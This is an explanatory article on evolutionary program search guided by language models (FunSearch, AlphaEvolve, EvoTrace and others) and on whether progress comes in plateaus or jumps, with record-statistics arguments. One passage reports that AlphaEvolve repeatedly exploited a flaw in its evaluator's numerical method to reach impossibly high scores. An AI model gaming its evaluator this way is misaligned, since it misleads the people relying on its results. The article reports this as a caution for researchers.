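# Plateaus and sudden jumps in evolutionary search guided by language models

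## How does a language model guide an evolutionary search?

Evolutionary search guided by a language model is a method for discovering computer programs. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes variations on existing programs. An automatic procedure runs and scores each variation, and the model uses the high-scoring programs as starting points in the next round. Google DeepMind made the method well known in December 2023 with FunSearch, which found new results in combinatorics. It extended the method in May 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which has also improved Google's data centres and chip designs. A related line of work began with Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves code that worked and builds later code on it.

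In both kinds of system, the best result often stays the same for a long time and then improves abruptly. The meaning of this pattern depends a good deal on how the system works, especially on which old programs it keeps and what information it gives the model for writing a new one.

### The loop

An evolutionary search guided by a language model has two requirements, set out in *EvoMaestro* (2026), a paper on steering such searches by hand. Solutions must be expressible as executable programs, and running a program safely must yield a computable and reasonably reliable measure of its quality. A person then supplies a starting program, which can be trivial, and an evaluator, the automatic procedure that runs and scores each candidate program. The system then repeats five steps.

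1. It selects one or more parents from the archive, the stored collection of earlier programs with their scores. Better programs have better odds.
2. It builds a prompt, a text for the language model that contains the parents and usually some instructions.
3. The model writes a new program, or an edit to a parent.
4. The evaluator runs the result, within limits on time and memory, and scores it.
5. If the program ran correctly, the system adds it to the archive, where it may become a parent in turn.

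A run is one complete search, from the starting program to the end of the budget. In FunSearch, the model's weights stay fixed throughout a run, so the model gets better at the task only through the programs that the archive puts in its prompt.

The evaluator has to reward partial progress. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), who introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, say that the system works best when the score measures how much a program has improved, not just whether it passes. Their example is MAX-SAT, where the task is to satisfy as many as possible of a list of logical conditions, and the number satisfied makes a natural score. Writing a good evaluator also takes a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months uncovering hidden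 constraints and adjusting what the search rewarded before it led to valid solutions.

### Edits by a model and edits at random

In 1992, long before language models could write code, John Koza's book *Genetic Programming* set out the idea of evolving programs. A classical system alters programs by mechanical rules, such as swapping one operation for another or splicing a branch of one program into a second. Its designer must decide in advance which operations the system may use, and that choice requires knowledge of the problem.

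The FunSearch team built a system that edited programs at random to test whether they needed a language model. Each mutation inserted a new variable at a random place in the program and assigned it the result of a random operation. It also deleted each existing operation with probability 0.1 and altered others with probability 0.2. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that the team used FunSearch's best programs to tune these rules, so that random edits could in principle reproduce those programs. Even so, they kept finding operations they had left out.

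Their test problem was to find a particular collection of 3,003 vectors. With Codey, a Google model for writing code, two of five runs found the full collection within about 2.5 million programs. Every random-mutation run fell at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs. This is one problem and a handful of runs, but the gap is wide in both score and number of programs. Random mutation still did better than the team expected, which they attributed to the rest of the system, so the model doesn't account for all of the search's success.

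A language model's edits are much better than random changes, most of which break a working program or do nothing useful. A model trained on human code has learned common routines, and it can make several changes at once that only help in combination. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a single proposal that doubles the number of blocks in an image-classification network and replaces its training algorithm with a related one. Random mutation would have to find those changes separately, and each intermediate program would have to score well enough to survive.

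The model does not need to understand the problem deeply to guide the search, and some of the programs it produces cannot run. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believed that FunSearch's model made little use of context about the problem, and they regarded it as a source of varied programs with occasional interesting ideas. Romera-Paredes, quoted in Scientific American, called it "a creativity engine".

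### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch became known for its work on the cap set problem in combinatorics. The problem concerns strings of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which are added digit by digit, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. A cap set is a collection of these strings, or vectors, in which no three different ones add up to all zeros. Geometrically, this means that no three of them lie on a line. The problem is to find how large a cap set can be.

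For *n* = 2 there are nine vectors, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding any of the other five would complete a forbidden triple. For example, 02 sums to zero with 00 and 01. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to *n* = 6. At *n* = 8 there are 6,561 vectors, and *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of combinations at roughly 10^760.

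FunSearch evolves only a priority function, a few lines of Python that take a vector and return a number, rather than searching through those combinations directly. A short greedy solver, written by hand and kept fixed, starts from an empty set, repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that completes no forbidden triple, and stops when no vector qualifies. The evaluator then counts the vectors in the finished set.

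Since the solver rejects illegal vectors, any priority function that runs produces a valid cap set, though a bad function produces a small one. The run began with a function that gives every vector the same priority. If the solver breaks ties in numerical order, that function selects exactly the vectors with no 2 in them, 256 of them when *n* = 8. The best function that FunSearch found gives 512, the largest cap set known in that dimension at the time, though few runs reached that size.

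The same division of labour applies to other problems. Ellenberg and colleagues, who rebuilt FunSearch for working mathematicians, describe how to build a large network without any loops of length four. The priority function ranks the possible links, and the solver adds them in that order, skipping any that would close such a loop. They stress that a priority function is good or bad only relative to a particular solver. A search that looks stuck is therefore stuck with respect to the solver it uses, and the same priority functions might rank quite differently under another.

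FunSearch builds each prompt from two programs in its archive. It sorts them by score and names the weaker one priority_v0 and the stronger one priority_v1. Below them it writes the first line of a function called priority_v2 and leaves the body for the model to fill in. In the published settings, the model does this four times per prompt. The version numbers give the model a pattern to continue, and because it sees two programs, it can combine ideas from both. The designers found that two programs worked better than one and that each additional program helped less.

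To choose the two programs to include in a prompt, FunSearch first groups programs into clusters, where all programs in a cluster have identical scores on every test input. Without such grouping, a thousand trivial rewrites of one program could dominate the selection. The grouping doesn't take into account how programs work. If the evaluator tests only *n* = 8, all programs that yield a cap set of 400 vectors share a cluster, even if they use different methods. A cluster is therefore not the same as an algorithmic family, which is a group of programs that solve the task by the same basic method and differ only in details.

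FunSearch then draws clusters at random, with a strong preference for high scores. The probability of drawing cluster *i*, with score *s_i*, is

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the clusters and *T* is a "temperature" that sets how strict the preference is. At a high temperature the draw is nearly even; as *T* approaches zero the top cluster nearly always wins. In the published settings *T* starts at 0.1, sinks towards zero as programs accumulate, and returns to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. That is strict from the outset. At *T* = 0.1, a cluster that scores one point higher is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to come up. When the score is a raw count of vectors, this rule comes close to always building on the leaders. Within a cluster, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

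FunSearch counteracts this strong pressure towards the current best mainly by dividing its archive into islands, which evolve separately for a time. There are ten islands, each starting with a copy of the initial program, and both parents in a prompt always come from the same island. Every four hours, the system ranks the islands by their best program and clears the lower five. It then refills each cleared island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

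The designers reasoned that any one population can reach a dead end, where small changes to its programs rarely produce anything stronger. Using ten populations gives the search ten attempts, and the resets move effort from the poor ones to the promising ones. However, each reset replaces half of the populations with offspring of the other half, so after several resets much of the archive may descend from very few programs.

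The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* compares the full system with a single-island version on the same 3,003-vector problem. The full system completed the collection in two of five runs and did better on average, while the single-island version never completed it. With so few runs, luck could easily explain the difference between two successes and none. Removing evolution altogether, so that the model always saw only the initial prompt, hurt performance more clearly.

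### What AlphaEvolve changed

FunSearch evolved one function of ten or twenty lines, while AlphaEvolve works on entire code files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. The user marks the blocks of code that may change, and the rest stays fixed. The model usually responds with a list of replacements, each quoting an exact passage of the current program and giving the new text for it. If the program is short, the model can rewrite all of it instead.

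Novikov and colleagues used two language models together in AlphaEvolve. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and generates most of the candidate programs. Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower but more capable, and the team expected its occasional suggestions to bring the larger advances. AlphaEvolve improves with better models, unlike the earlier FunSearch, which gained nothing from larger ones.

The prompts can also contain much more information, including several earlier programs with their scores and outputs, equations, and research papers supplied by the user. The system can vary the wording of its instructions at random. It can also have a model write instructions and evolve these in a separate archive.

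AlphaEvolve tests each new program in stages, starting with small, quick tests and moving on to harder ones only if the program does well enough, so little time is wasted on poor candidates. This makes it practical to spend around 100 hours of computing on one promising program, whereas each evaluation in FunSearch had to finish within about 20 minutes on a single processor. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of samples from the language model, compared with millions for FunSearch. Five hundred evaluations without progress are therefore a tiny part of a FunSearch run but can be a sizeable part of an AlphaEvolve run.

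The AlphaEvolve paper describes the archive as inspired by islands and by an older algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates by traits other than their score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, mentions program length and code complexity as examples of such traits. These two traits would form a grid, with length along one side and complexity along the other. Each cell holds the best program found so far with that combination of traits, and a new program has to beat only the one in its own cell. A long, complicated program with a mediocre score can therefore stay in the grid as long as no other long, complicated program does better. FunSearch's sampling rule would almost never select it as a parent, but the grid keeps it available, and it may contain part of an idea that a later program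 completes.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve different kinds of things. For many mathematical problems, it evolved programs that search for a better mathematical object. Each program had a fixed time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, and started from the best object that earlier programs had found. Early programs tended to be good at making large improvements to a crude object, and later ones at making fine adjustments. Because later programs start from better objects, a program's score depends partly on when it ran, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better program.

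A program's lineage is the chain of parents linking it to the starting program. In one of AlphaEvolve's searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, 15 mutations together changed the optimizer, the starting values and the definition of the error that the procedure tried to reduce.

### Open systems, and where the field stands

DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code, and outside researchers soon wrote their own versions. OpenEvolve is the most direct of these. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) describes it as an open-source engine that packages AlphaEvolve's inner loop for use in any domain.

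ShinkaEvolve, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is designed to waste fewer evaluations (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025). It compares each new program with those already on the island before running it. If the code is too similar to an existing program, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. ShinkaEvolve also learns during a run which of several language models to call, using a rule that gives disproportionately more credit for large, sudden improvements. A model receives credit of e^g − 1, where *g* is the gain over the parent or the starting program, whichever scored higher, and no credit if there is no gain. A gain of 2 therefore brings about 60 times the credit of a gain of 0.1, although it is only 20 times as large. Lange and colleagues chose this form to favour models that make bold changes over those that make safe, small ones.

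GEPA evolves prompts instead of programs. A language model writes a reflection on how an earlier prompt performed and then revises that prompt. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), which critiques how researchers evaluate these searches, cites GEPA alongside OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

Some parts of these systems may be unnecessary. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that calls the model once per round and keeps only the best candidate so far, with no archive or islands. The script broke ten circle-packing records for $28, though circle packing is only one type of problem, and a well-studied one.

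By late 2026 the method is a commercial product. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, announced AlphaEvolve's general release on July 9. Customers run the evaluator on their own machines and send the scores back to Google. Their searches are small by FunSearch's standards. The retailer Coolblue reported 200 iterations, and the payments company Klarna reported nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now lists FunSearch as "legacy".

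Research has moved towards giving the models more to do than write the next edit. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), persistent agents design and run experiments as part of the search. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) reports that DeepMind has turned to improving quantum algorithms with teams of agents combined with formal verification, which is machine-checked proof that a result is correct.

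### Reading a progress curve

Nearly every paper in this field has a chart of the best-so-far score, the highest score that any program in the run has reached up to a given evaluation. If the scores are s_1, s_2, s_3 and so on, the best-so-far score after evaluation *t* is their running maximum:

B_t = max(s_1, …, s_t)

A new best is an evaluation that raises the best-so-far score by any amount. A plateau is a stretch of evaluations in which that score does not change. A jump is a new best whose gain is large compared with those of the other new bests in the same run. Some papers call every new best a breakthrough, which can overstate gains as small as a rounding difference.

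Here is an invented run of ten evaluations on the cap set problem at *n* = 8.

| Evaluation | Score | Best so far | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | starting program |
| 2 | 248 | 256 | no change |
| 3 | 260 | 260 | new best, gain of 4 |
| 4 | 251 | 260 | plateau begins |
| 5 | 259 | 260 | plateau |
| 6 | 260 | 260 | plateau (a tie is not a new best) |
| 7 | 255 | 260 | plateau ends after this evaluation |
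| 8 | 322 | 322 | new best, gain of 62: a jump |
| 9 | 318 | 322 | no change |
| 10 | 325 | 325 | new best, gain of 3 |

The run has three new bests and one jump. Its longest plateau lasts four evaluations, and two others last one evaluation each, at evaluations 2 and 9. These lengths depend on whether the researcher counts programs that crash, which use up an attempt without producing a score. Counting them makes the reported plateaus longer.

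Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on the other gains in the run, including later ones. The gain of 62 at evaluation 8 stands out next to gains of 4 and 3, but it would look ordinary if the run had gone on to produce gains of 90 and 120, so nobody can be sure of a jump at the moment it happens. The size of a gain also doesn't show whether the result is a discovery. One of the mathematical records in the AlphaEvolve paper moved a value from 0.380926 to 0.380924, while a run can make a large jump to a solution that is already in textbooks.

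The curve also leaves out most of the search. Suppose the program at evaluation 8 descends from the one at evaluation 5, which scored 259 and set no record. The decisive change may then have entered the archive in the middle of the plateau, three evaluations before the best-so-far score changed.

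## How often do scores advance in jumps?

The two results that made these systems famous were both step improvements on published records. FunSearch found a cap set in dimension 8 with 512 vectors, where the largest known before had 496. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice takes 49, and according to Novikov and colleagues, nobody had improved on that in this setting for 56 years.

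A published record compares a run's final score with the previous best, but doesn't show whether the run reached that score in one jump or through many small gains. AlphaEvolve's work on kissing numbers is an example. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that the search had a fixed number of spheres of radius 1 to place, and that its score was their total overlap. Each pair of spheres whose centres were a distance *d* of less than 2 apart added a penalty of 2 − *d*. This total can shrink by any amount, but the record rises only when the total falls below about 10^-20, which is close enough to zero to prove that an exact arrangement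 exists. The record therefore had to rise by a whole sphere, even if the score within the run improved gradually.

Measuring how often scores jump within runs requires data from individual runs, and the best-known papers include little of it. The FunSearch supplement has a histogram of final sizes for the cap set problem but no curves, so it doesn't show whether the successful runs reached 512 in a jump or gradually. It does plot individual runs for the 3,003-vector problem, five for each of two language models and five with random edits. Novikov and colleagues plot curves for matrix multiplication, but these are averages over several problem sizes.

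### How often runs reach the record

What Romera-Paredes and colleagues do report in detail is how often a run succeeds, and this varies enormously between problems.

| Problem | What counts as success | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap set, *n* = 8 | 512 vectors | 4 of 140 |
| Related collection of 792 vectors | the full collection | 3 of 5 |
| Related collection of 3,003 vectors | the full collection | 2 of 5 |
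| Three related collections, five runs each | a better bound on how fast cap sets grow with *n* | 15 of 15 |
| Packing items into bins as they arrive | fewer bins than two standard rules | 10 of 10 |

At a success rate of 4 in 140, a team that made only five cap set runs would have about an 87% chance of never reaching 512. The team would then see five curves flatten out below the record and might reasonably conclude that the method had reached its limit. On bin packing, the same system beat the two standard rules every time. Its programs used 0.44% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while the rules used 4.20% and 3.90% more.

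Hit rates also depend on the method. In *X-evolve*, Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) had the language model mark parts of each program as adjustable and list several options for each part, and a separate search then tried combinations. Their system reached 512 in three of five runs. This result can't be compared directly with FunSearch's, because their prompt for the cap set problem also included a hint about the kind of symmetry to look for, and they say that such hints helped a great deal.

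The waiting time before a success varies too. Zhai and colleagues counted how many calls to the language model their system needed to match a known record on a graph problem. With one Llama model, three runs that differed only in their random seed needed 456, 2,077 and 3,680 calls, so the slowest needed about eight times as many as the fastest. A long wait for a new best score is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong with a run.

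### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several and fell short in others.

Their progress curves come from one problem and are again averages, over as many as 100 runs. Averaging can hide jumps that happen at different times in different runs. Suppose that ten runs each jump once from 0 to 1, the first at evaluation 10, the second at evaluation 20 and so on. Their average climbs by only 0.1 every ten evaluations, although each run makes its whole gain in a single jump. The curves are good evidence of how many model calls a run needs (about twice as many with a cheap model as with an expensive one), but they don't show whether single runs advance in jumps.

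The remarks on individual problems give more detail, and the pattern of progress they describe varies. On the Kakeya needle problem, which asks how little area a set of overlapping thin triangles can cover, AlphaEvolve beat a published construction within 5 to 10 steps, or one to two hours. Another problem concerns a constant that measures how flat a function can become when it is combined with itself in a certain way. The constant is at most 1, and the best known lower bound was 0.88922. A quick experiment with AlphaEvolve raised the bound to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a solution in the direction that improves it fastest. The team let AlphaEvolve run for longer, and after a few hours it also started using gradient-based methods. Several hours later it had added further techniques and reached 0.961.

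Most of that improvement came after the change of method, which is consistent with a plateau that ends when the search finds a new approach. But the paper gives only these few values, so the score could have risen from 0.8962 to 0.961 in one jump or in hundreds of steps. The final function also had 50,000 pieces, and the team expects more pieces to raise the bound further, so some of the gain may come from finer resolution.

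Some apparent jumps come from outside the search. One problem asks for the smallest set of points in a finite plane of *q*² points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets smaller than the whole plane by an amount of order *q* log *q*. The team then reran the experiment, telling the system only that a reduction of about *q*^(3/2) was possible, which is far more when *q* is large. It immediately found sets with a reduction of that order. Anyone who saw the two results but not the prompts would take this for a breakthrough by the search.

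A jump can also come from a flaw in the evaluator. On the first problem the team attempted, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated the function's properties numerically. Every time, the search eventually found a wildly irregular function that exploited the numerical method and got an impossibly high score. Such a jump looks the same as a real discovery on a progress curve, so someone has to check the program to tell them apart.

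The choice of score can also cause plateaus. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, the team based the score on the distances between the cylinders instead of counting how many touched. A count can't reward an arrangement in which two cylinders have moved closer but don't yet touch, so it produces plateaus even while the search is making progress. With the distance-based score, the search was faster and more successful.

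### EvoTrace: 121 recorded runs

The most complete source on whole runs is EvoTrace, a dataset that Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues describe in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (May 2026). It records every program in 121 runs of 100 iterations each, along with the program's score, prompt and parent. The team left out any run that they couldn't replay against its original evaluator.

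The runs come from four search systems: OpenEvolve (44 runs), ShinkaEvolve (18), GEPA (29) and EvoX (30). GEPA is used here to rewrite programs instead of prompts, and EvoX changes its own search strategy during a run. Of the 16 tasks, six are mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles into a square. The other ten are C++ problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. These ten have no perfect answer, and programs compete for the best score. Five language models wrote the programs, mainly a reasoning model from DeepSeek. The others include two Claude models and a Gemini model. The dataset contains 10,672 programs.

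Pelleriti and colleagues call the dominant pattern "jackpot-then-flat". They base this on the lineage of each run's final best program. The chain of parents back to the start is short, with a median depth of 6 on the mathematical problems and 4 on the contest problems. A typical run produces about 100 programs, so more than 90 of them fall outside this chain.

This finding about wasted search supports the "flat" part of the phrase less well than it seems to. A dead branch can still set new bests before another branch overtakes it, so the best score may rise steadily even in a run with a short winning lineage. The paper doesn't report how long plateaus lasted or how large the gains were.

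Short lineages are also what one would expect from a search that builds on many different programs. Imagine that every new program picks its parent at random from all the earlier ones, with no regard to score. The program at iteration *k* then lies on average

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*

edits away from the starting program. For *k* = 75 this is about 4.9, and for *k* = 49 about 4.5. The real systems favour good parents and some of them divide their archive into islands, so the comparison is rough. Still, depths of 6 and 4 are close enough to these figures that they are poor evidence for a jackpot.

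The timing of the final best is more direct evidence. On the mathematical problems, the median run found its best program about 75% of the way through, so half of the runs were still improving in the last quarter of the budget. That is hard to reconcile with an early jackpot followed by no further improvement. On the contest problems the median was 49%, so a typical run found no new best in its second half. "Jackpot-then-flat" fits the contest runs better than the mathematical ones, but even for the contest runs, the timing shows only when the improvement stopped, not whether it came in one large step.

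For the contest problems there is a further doubt about what the gains are worth. The search sees a public score, while AtCoder ranks programs on a separate set of private tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs of 30 runs on the private tests. In nine runs the final program was better than the starting one on both sets, and in nine it had improved in public and got worse in private. The rest didn't move on the private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve's run gained 1,606 rating points in private and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although both had gained in public. A jump on the public curve may thus be no improvement at all. (The complete records also allowed the team to classify the edits, rerun the prompts behind new bests and test how much of the gain came from tuning constants.)

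A run of 100 iterations is also short compared with runs of AlphaEvolve and FunSearch, so EvoTrace covers only what would be the start of a larger search.

### Early gains and late new bests

*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) shows both a fast start and late progress in the same runs. A planner looks for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as delivering packages by truck. It works faster if it can estimate the remaining cost without ever overestimating it. It can get such an estimate by solving a simplified problem that keeps only some of the facts. The study used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that choose which facts to keep, running it for 100 iterations on each of seven kinds of planning problem. Programs earned credit for choosing a valid set of facts and for making the planner examine few states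 and finish quickly.

On all seven problems, most of the improvement came within the first five iterations, but on six of them the best program appeared at iteration 50 or later. It appeared at iteration 90 on a problem about making and serving sandwiches, and at iteration 99 on the package delivery problem, one step before the end of the budget. The exception was the satellite problem, where the best program appeared at iteration 9 and the whole run gained only 0.009 points.

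Most of the gain came early, so the later new bests, which were separated by plateaus, must have been small by comparison. The early jump was large in good part because the starting program was deliberately naive and looked at each goal separately. Almost any sensible idea from the language model would have beaten it. With a stronger starting program, the same search might have had no early jump.

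The size of the gain was again a poor predictor of the quality of the result. The elevator scheduling problem had the largest improvement of the seven, 0.484 points, but its evolved program allowed the planner to solve only 4 of 30 new elevator problems, while a simple method that systematically tries small sets of facts solved 20. On the delivery problem, which reached a new best score at iteration 99, the evolved program solved 13 tasks and the best alternative solved 12.

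### The case for steady progress

The strongest evidence against the view that scores advance in rare jumps comes from *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (April 2026). They ran the same simple search with 15 language models on eight tasks to find out why some models get much better results than others. The tasks were of four kinds, with two of each: finding short routes through 30 or 60 cities, improving the wording of prompts, finding equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing bins. The search evolves routes in the first kind and text in the second, rather than programs.

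Each run had 30 generations, and the model normally produced ten candidates per generation. The parents came from the top 20% of the population, and the search had no islands. Each combination of model and task had two runs from the same starting population, and all the runs together produced about 72,000 candidates.

Zhang and colleagues call any new best score a "breakthrough", however small. A model's breakthrough rate is the share of generations in which the best score so far rises, so a run with six such generations out of 30 has a rate of 0.2. They compared this rate with the model's zero-shot performance, which is the best of 12 answers it gives without search or feedback.

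Zero-shot performance alone explained about 10% of the variation in final scores between models (R² = 0.103), and the breakthrough rate alone explained about 20% (R² = 0.198). Together they explained about 25%. The novelty of a model's candidates, measured as the distance to the nearest earlier candidate, explained almost none of the variation.

GPT-4o had the best average zero-shot score of the 15 models, but Mistral-24B, a much smaller model that ranked seventh without search, had the best average after search. On the 60-city route problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-7B started from similar zero-shot scores. Gemini kept improving and concentrated on a shrinking region of similar routes, while Mistral-7B kept producing very different routes and gained little from them. This matches the paper's general description of strong optimizers as making frequent small gains and weak ones as making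 sporadic gains and then stagnating.

There is a difficulty with using the breakthrough rate as an explanation. The final score is the starting score plus all the gains along the way. If *r* is the breakthrough rate over 30 generations and *g* is the average gain in a generation that has one, then

final score = starting score + 30 × *r* × *g*

All the models started each task from the same population, so their final scores can differ only through the rate, *r*, and the size of the gains, *g*. A higher rate goes with a better result almost by definition. Surprisingly, the rate explains only a fifth of the variation. Much of the rest must come from *g*, which the analysis leaves out. The regression therefore supports "frequent" but doesn't test "small".

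Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a new candidate beats the parents in its prompt, which they call the local refinement rate. This measure is less circular, because a candidate can beat its parents without setting a new best. It was the strongest predictor they found. Combined with zero-shot performance and the average distance between parent and offspring, it brought the explained share to 37%.

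One experiment tested whether refinement causes good results by pairing a strong refiner with a weak one of similar zero-shot ability and letting the weak one write a growing share of the candidates in each generation. It paired Mistral-24B with Mistral-7B on the 60-city route problem, and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on bin packing. On both tasks, the final results and the refinement rate fell steeply and steadily as the weak model's share grew. On a prompt-writing task, the effect was weaker and less consistent.

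This is better evidence than a correlation because the team changed the mixture themselves, but it doesn't isolate the effect of refinement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two models in a pair also differ in other ways, and it's unsurprising that a search does worse when it uses the worse optimizer more. Mixing models doesn't always hurt. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did better when it occasionally called a cheaper model than when it used only expensive ones, and they suspect that the cheaper model's different suggestions added useful variety. Zhai and colleagues mixed two models hoping for a similar benefit but saw no significant change.

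Whether a model is a strong or weak optimizer also depends on the task. Mistral-7B, the paper's example of aimless drift on the route problem, had the highest final score of the 15 models on the equation-finding task.

Most of the 15 models date from 2024, and one has only a billion parameters. Few people would now choose the weakest of them for a search like this, so the pattern of sporadic gains and stagnation may not reflect current practice well. However, EvoTrace used more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and its typical contest run still stopped improving halfway through.

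### How far the two studies conflict

Much of the disagreement between Pelleriti and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues comes from what they count. EvoTrace records single programs, while the breakthrough rate is measured per generation of about ten candidates. Suppose a very good optimizer raises its best score in half of its 30 generations, with one new best each time. Measured by generation, this is frequent progress and can look like steady refinement. But the run has only 15 new bests in 300 evaluations, so it can look like a series of plateaus when single programs are counted.

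The two papers also differ in that one describes a typical run and the other compares good models with bad ones. It may well be true both that most runs spend most of their time on plateaus and that better models have shorter plateaus. Both findings also fit with a gradual slowdown. Zhang and colleagues found that new bests come mostly in the early generations, for strong and weak models together. The final bests in EvoTrace and the planning study came late, which shows that new bests become rarer without stopping altogether.

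There is still disagreement about whether a few large gains or many small ones account for most of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues say that good runs depart from the classical evolutionary pattern of rare, large breakthroughs separated by long plateaus, while a "jackpot" implies such a breakthrough. The natural way to settle this is to calculate the share of a run's total gain that comes from its largest single increase in the best score. In the invented cap set run at the end of the previous section, the jump accounts for 62 of the 69 vectors gained, or 90%. Neither paper reports this share, but both teams have released their run records, so anyone could calculate it. The closest published result is the planning study's finding that most of the gain came in the first five of 100 iterations, but those runs began from a program that was easy to beat.

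## Would chance alone produce the same staircase?

A best-so-far score can never fall, so its curve is a staircase whatever produces the scores. Someone who repeatedly rolls a hundred-sided die and records the highest roll so far will see quick gains at first, then long plateaus with an occasional step. Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017), in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, show that the same staircase appears for any series of measurements, and mention physical systems that advance this way, such as a boundary inside a magnet that sticks and then slips.

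The shape of the curve is therefore not evidence that a search makes its discoveries in bursts. To support a claim about jumps, researchers have to show that the steps are larger, or the plateaus longer, than chance alone would produce.

### New bests among independent draws

The simplest comparison is a search that never learns anything. It sends the language model the same prompt every time, so each score is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Suppose also that the scores are continuous, so that no two are exactly equal. Evaluation *t* is a new best if it has the highest of the first *t* scores. Only their order distinguishes these draws, and shuffling them would change nothing, so each is equally likely to be the highest. Hence

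P(new best at evaluation *t*) = 1/*t*

*Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) calls this the stick-shuffling argument. It doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so the result is the same for easy and hard problems, and for strong and weak models.

Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of new bests in a run of *T* evaluations, counting the first evaluation as one:

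1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T* ≈ ln *T* + 0.577

Chance alone would produce about 6.8 new bests on average in 512 evaluations, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. Half of the expected new bests fall within the first 17 evaluations, so chance would also produce the pattern Zhang and colleagues found, in which new bests come mostly in the early generations.

A similar argument gives the chance that a plateau will end soon. After *t* evaluations, suppose the search makes *m* more. The highest of all *t* + *m* scores is equally likely to be any of them. If it is among the last *m*, the search has found at least one new best in that time, so

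P(at least one new best in the next *m*) = *m*/(*t* + *m*)

| Evaluations so far | Expected new bests | Chance of another in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 50% |
| 512 | 6.8 | 16% |
| 6,000 | 9.3 | 1.6% |
| 2.5 million | 15.3 | 0.004% |

For independent draws, the chance of a new best depends on how many evaluations the run has made, not on how long the current plateau has lasted. After 400 evaluations, the chance of a new best in the next 100 is 20%, whether the last one came at evaluation 12 or 399. Any escape rate measured on real runs needs to be compared with this figure. Average plateau length is a poor summary for the same reason. Wergen notes that the mean wait between new bests is infinite for such draws, so the average in any real sample depends mostly on when the runs stopped.

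The highest of *T* independent draws is also equally likely to come at any point, so the median run would find its final best halfway through. In EvoTrace, the median contest run found its best program 49% of the way through, almost exactly as chance predicts. A mixture of runs that stalled early and runs that kept improving could give the same median, so the match doesn't prove that the contest searches learned nothing. The median mathematical run found its best program 75% of the way through, which suggests that those searches were building on their earlier programs. In the planning study, six of seven runs found their best program at iteration 50 or later. With independent draws, at least six of seven would do so about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of learning.

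### The longest plateau

Luck also produces very long plateaus. A run can be divided into blocks, each starting with a new best and ending just before the next one. The last block starts at the run's highest score, which is equally likely to occur anywhere, so this block takes up half the run on average. The evaluations before it form a shorter random run, whose last block averages half of that shorter run. The longest block is at least as long as the last one and sometimes longer, so it averages more than half the full run.

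The exact figure comes from a link with permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of items. If the scores are ranked from 1 for the lowest to *T* for the highest, a run of five evaluations might give the order 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. Cutting before each new best gives the blocks (2 1), (4 3) and (5). Mathematicians use this same notation for the cycles of a permutation, which are groups of items that change places in a circle. Here 2 and 1 swap, 4 and 3 swap, and 5 stays put.

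Every permutation breaks up into cycles in only one way. If you write each cycle with its highest number first and put the cycles in increasing order of those numbers, you get exactly one list of ranks. This pairs each possible run with one permutation, whose cycles have the same lengths as the run's blocks. The longest cycle of a large random permutation contains on average 62.4% of the items (the Golomb–Dickman constant), so the longest block takes up the same average share of a long run, or about 320 of 512 evaluations.

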